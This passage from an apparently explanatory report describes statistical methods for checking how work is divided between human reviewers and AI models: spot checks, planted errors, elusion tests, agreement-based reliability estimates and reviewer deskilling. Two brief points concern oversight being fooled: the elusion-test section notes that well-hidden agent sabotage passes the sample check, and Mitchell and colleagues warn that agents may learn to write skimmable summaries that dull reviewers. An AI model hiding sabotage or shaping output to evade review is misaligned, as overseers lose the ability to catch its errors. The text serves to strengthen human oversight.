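At ten minutes each, 300 checks take a person 50 hours, plus the expert's time. Showing the expert only the disagreements could save money, but it would hide errors that the person and the model share. In the results for Sonnet and unaided raters, exactly one side was right on 282 items in 1,000, and both were wrong on 220. If all of these had been yes/no questions, both sides would have given the same wrong answer on the 220, and the expert would have seen none of them. The expert should therefore also check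 a random sample of the agreements. The expert also needs the right knowledge, which an outside fact-checker would lack on the hardship fund.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) shows that checking only uncertain items can be misleading. An AI agent had labelled a collection of records, and auditors reviewed a random sample of 293 along with every record that had a low-confidence label. In the random sample, they added 136 labels the agent had missed and removed 30. In the 25 low-confidence records not already in the sample, they removed 25 labels and added two. Someone who saw only those 25 records would have concluded that the agent applied too many labels, when it more often left labels out.

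Spot checks can also adjust the router's threshold automatically. In a method by Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people review every item on which the model's confidence is below a threshold, and a random share *γ* of the rest. The developer chooses *α*, the share of the model's errors that may escape review, and a step size, *η*. The threshold then moves each time a reviewer finds an error:

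- If the error was below the threshold, the threshold falls by *ηα*.
- If a spot check found it above the threshold, the threshold rises by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*)/*γ*.

With *α* at 10%, *γ* at 5% and *η* at 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.001 in the first case and rises by 0.17 in the second. The rise is much larger partly because a 5% spot check finds one in 20 errors above the threshold, so each error it finds represents about 19 others that it missed.

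Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*, where *n* is the expected number of errors the model makes. This holds even if the model or its inputs change over time. In the example, the maximum difference is 120/*n*. With 12,000 expected errors, the expected share is within one percentage point of the 10% target, but with 1,200 it could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The method therefore suits large volumes of routine errors better than rare sabotage. It also assumes that reviewers correct every error they look at. If they lack the knowledge to recognise an error, the threshold does not change.

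### Planted cases

When real errors are rare, a developer can plant some. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the weapon, the software reveals that it was fake; otherwise it records a miss.

In a routing system, the developer should plant errors before the router, so that the errors test the assignment as well as the reviewers. Suppose the developer plants 100 errors. The model confidently approves 30, and the router sends the other 70 to people, who catch 56 and miss 14. The developer then mixes the 30 that the model approved with clean items and gives them to people, who catch 24 of the errors. The developer also looks up the model's verdicts on the 14 errors that people missed and finds that the model was right on five.

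| Outcome | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| A person received the error and caught it | 56 |
| The model kept an error that people could catch | 24 |
| A person missed an error that the model had caught | 5 |
| Neither caught it | 15 |

A developer who planted errors only in the reviewers' queue would find that people catch 80% and never learn about the 24.

Reviewers also need clean cases because, as Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out, someone who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. They use a standard measure of how well a reviewer separates faulty work from sound work:

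*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean items has a *d′* of 1.645. One who catches 79% but wrongly flags 20% has almost the same *d′*. The second reviewer flags items more readily but is no better at telling errors apart from sound work.

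Tests of a reviewer's skill need to be fairly large. According to Gan and Gan, a *d′* of 1.645 measured on 100 faulty and 100 clean cases has a standard error of about 0.25. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 95% range for the share of errors the reviewer would catch is then roughly 31% to 69%. A test of this size can detect a large drop in skill but not a small one.

Planting errors takes less work than auditing because the developer already knows the answers, but someone has to write realistic errors and remove them before they reach a user or a training set. The main weakness is that people can plant only errors they have thought of. A developer who does not know that the hardship fund has closed cannot plant a false claim that it is open. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and frequent planting may keep reviewers unusually alert.

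Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving human reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read the documents that the software ranks as probably relevant and discard the rest unread. To find out what they have missed, they read a random sample of the discarded pile. The share of relevant documents in that pile is called elusion, and the check is an elusion test.

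The test uses the same kind of sample as a random audit, but it estimates what proportion of all the problems the system has found. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 transcripts from AI agents. It discards 90,000 as safe and sends the other 10,000 to people, who confirm problems in 800. People then read a random sample of 1,500 discarded transcripts and find three problems.

- Elusion is 3/1,500, or 0.2%.
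- The discarded pile probably contains about 0.2% × 90,000 = 180 problems.
- The system has therefore found about 800/(800 + 180), or 82%, of all the problems.

The system is missing almost a fifth of the problems, even though elusion is only 0.2%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only three problems. The 95% range for the number of problems in the discarded pile is about 37 to 530, so the system may have found anywhere from 60% to 96% of all problems.

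The earlier result of no errors in 300 checks is even less reassuring here, because an error rate just under 1% would leave almost 900 problems in the discarded pile, more than people had found. To show with 95% confidence that the system had found at least 90% of the problems, people would need to read about 3,000 discarded transcripts and find no problems in them.

The test therefore takes the most work when problems are rare, which is also when a developer most wants to discard transcripts unread. If an agent hides its sabotage well enough to fool the person reading the sample, the test will count the transcript as safe.

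### Disagreement without right answers

Disagreements between evaluators are easy to collect and give some information about their errors even if nobody knows the right answers. If two evaluators disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong. When they disagree on 10% of items, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error rates, because both may be wrong on the same items.

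With three or more evaluators, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 and applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The method treats the right answers as unknown. It starts with rough estimates of them, for instance from a majority vote, and uses these to estimate each evaluator's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the evaluators who look more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

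A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three evaluators answer yes/no questions, make independent errors, and are each as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies of two of them, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items and the evaluators are all better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

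The result depends heavily on the evaluators making independent errors. Suppose that a person is right 80% of the time and two models are each right 70% of the time, but the models agree with each other on 90% of items because they share most of their mistakes. Each model agrees with the person on 62% of items. The same equations then give an estimated accuracy of 63% for the person and 95% for each model.

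The method has reversed the ranking, and a developer who trusted it would take work away from the best evaluator. The overlap in this example is realistic, since it corresponds to an error correlation of 0.76, and GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 in forecasting. More elaborate versions of the method can allow for some dependence, but without the right answers to check against, it is hard to tell whether two models agree because both are right or because they are making the same mistake.

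### How many human labels a model judge can save

Random human checks can correct for errors that all the models share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines the judgements of several models with human labels on a random 5% to 15% of items. In one test, all the model judges failed together on about 8% of items, but the estimates remained valid because their accuracy depended on the random audits. The models affected only how many human labels the method needed.

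The simplest way to combine expert and model judgments is to measure the model judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a model judge approves 84% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark a random 200 of them and approve 78%, while the judge approves 85% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate on that sample is seven points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 77%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many expert labels this can save. However many answers the judge marks, the number of expert labels needed for a given precision falls at most to this share of the original number:

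1 − *ρ*²

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. They prove that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, provided that the judge does at least as well as chance. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the labels.

The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a model answers 90% of items correctly, and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of items, with its errors split evenly between passing wrong answers and failing right ones. The correlation between the judge's and experts' verdicts is then 0.44, so the developer still needs 240 of the 300 labels, or 80%. When Dorner and colleagues tested pass/fail judgements on two common benchmarks, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

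The correction is still necessary when the agreement rate is high. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time could overstate a model's accuracy by ten percentage points if all its mistakes are wrong answers marked correct.

This limit is especially strict for the items a router leaves to the model. If the model is right on 98% of them, a judge would have to agree with the experts on more than 98% before it could reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A developer can avoid the limit when judging is easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference answer. The result also applies to lay raters, so their majority vote is a poor substitute for expert labels when the model is more accurate than they are.

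### Overrides as evidence

Some evidence of misassignment builds up during ordinary work. When people can overrule a model, their overrides may point to items the model got wrong.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff in August 2016. The tool scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call if the estimated risk of the child being removed from home was high enough. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

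Staff investigated 66% of the calls that needed approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those that the tool had put in this group by mistake. Of the calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had recognised real risks that the scores did not reflect.

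De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons. Staff could hear the call and look up the original records, so they did not depend on the faulty inputs. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only a model's summary has neither advantage.

A single override is still weak evidence. Staff dismissed 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly put in the high-risk group, but also 34% of all calls in that group. Staff apparently did not identify the fault itself. Similarly, few of the physicians in the heart-sound study reported that their AI had got worse. The researchers think staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score.

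The comparison is also limited because it counts an output as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, and such an output could still be right about the child. Social workers' decisions are a better test, but they exist only for the calls that staff chose to investigate, so selective labels are a problem here too.

A developer can learn more from overrides by recording the reason for each one and counting them by topic. If the manager keeps overruling the model on claims about services, an expert can check a sample of these cases and decide whether the manager should get all such claims. Recording overrides takes little effort, but it cannot reveal errors in items that people never see.

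A low override rate may mean that the model is right or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at review times as well. If people approve as many items as before but spend less time on each, or spend no longer on complicated plans than on simple ones, their attention may be slipping. Practice can also make people faster, so planted errors are useful for telling practice from inattention.

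### How a right assignment goes stale

An assignment that was right when the developer made it can be wrong a few months later, most obviously because models improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that human experts score about 65% on the science questions in GPQA, while a version of GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023 and the best model scored about 94% in 2026. A rule that sent such questions to scientists would have been sensible in 2023 but would now often replace a right answer with a wrong one. DeShong and colleagues warn that a developer's choice of model judge can also go out of date within months, and they recommend having a repeatable way to choose a judge rather than staying loyal to a particular model.

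Inputs also change, for example when the nursing home closes a service or opens a second building with different contracts. The model still gives confident verdicts, but some now concern facts it has never seen. Gan and Gan call this a silent failure because the checker still runs while its accuracy falls. Old test cases will not reveal it, so the developer has to test the model on cases from current work.

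People may also lose skill when a machine does their usual work. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

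The fall was larger than chance would easily produce, but the study did not randomise doctors or periods, and the patients differed somewhat. It also did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), noted that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload might explain the result.

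A more recent trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
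| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for other factors, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using the AI as before. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7% (95% range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). A loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. The two studies used different AI systems and measured different things, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies are a reason to test people's unaided skill rather than assume it has declined.

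Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires, because people mostly approve steps and rarely do the underlying work. They add that this decline could reinforce itself, because an agent trained on tired reviewers' approvals may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewers less careful. Their argument draws on automation research and early reports about AI agents, and nobody has yet measured the whole cycle.

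An organisation may let its staff's skills decline even if it foresees the loss. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, organisations decide how much to spend on maintaining those skills. With the weakest automated checker, an organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the strongest, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because it no longer pays for routine practice. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the incentive to cut practice is plausible because a skilled person adds less on an ordinary day when the checker is better.

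People can also improve, as the raters who practised fact-checking did, so a developer who tests only for decline may keep giving the model work that people could now do better.

### When to test again and reassign

A workable routine combines several of these methods, since each one misses something that another can find.

1. Keep a private set of items with expert answers for each topic, and regularly replace some of them with items from current work.
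2. Run every new or updated model on the set before it takes over any work. The developer can reuse people's earlier independent answers, so this costs little.
3. Each month, have people judge a random sample of the items the model kept, and have an expert check the disagreements and some of the agreements.
4. Plant errors before the router, including errors like those the audits have found.
5. Every few months, test reviewers on new faulty and clean cases without the model's help.

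Gan and Gan report that American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return, and all operators take a yearly operating test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules to keep people who check AI in practice, with a minimum amount of unaided work based on how well they need to detect errors.

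Some events should trigger an extra test straight away.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| The developer installs or updates a model | Run it on the labelled set, topic by topic |
| A new kind of item appears, or relevant facts change | Send all such items to both evaluators for a while |
| A monthly audit finds far more errors than usual | Double-assign more items from the topics concerned |
| A reviewer misses more planted errors but raises no fewer false alarms | Give them a break, then test them without the model |
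| Overrides on one topic rise or fall sharply | Have an expert settle a random sample |

If the model is normally wrong on 1% of the items it keeps, eight errors in an audit of 300 is a reasonable threshold for "far more than usual". An audit of that size would have three errors on average, and eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 85 audits.

An increase in errors is a reason to investigate but not yet to reassign the work, because the other evaluator may be doing worse on the same items. To compare the two, the developer can have both judge items from one topic and count only those on which exactly one is right. If they were equally good, a split of 16 to 4 or wider in 20 such cases would occur about 1% of the time, so a split that wide is good evidence for giving the topic to the evaluator that was right more often. A developer who runs this test on 20 topics has about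 a one in five chance of at least one false alarm, so the test is worth repeating on new items before making a permanent change. Where a mistake could do serious harm, both evaluators should judge every item in the meantime.

Sometimes the best change is to divide the work on a topic differently between the person and the model. A person who loses to the model 16 to 4 may still know something the model doesn't, and the test of swapping judgements between similar cases could detect this. The developer could then let the model decide and ask the person only to raise objections, reversing the roles in the German breast-screening study.

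Moving work back to people takes longer than moving it to a model. In an example by Gan and Gan, staff lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above the minimum skill level until then, they need to start 37% above it. A developer who plans to fall back on the accountant if the model fails should therefore keep the accountant checking some loans.
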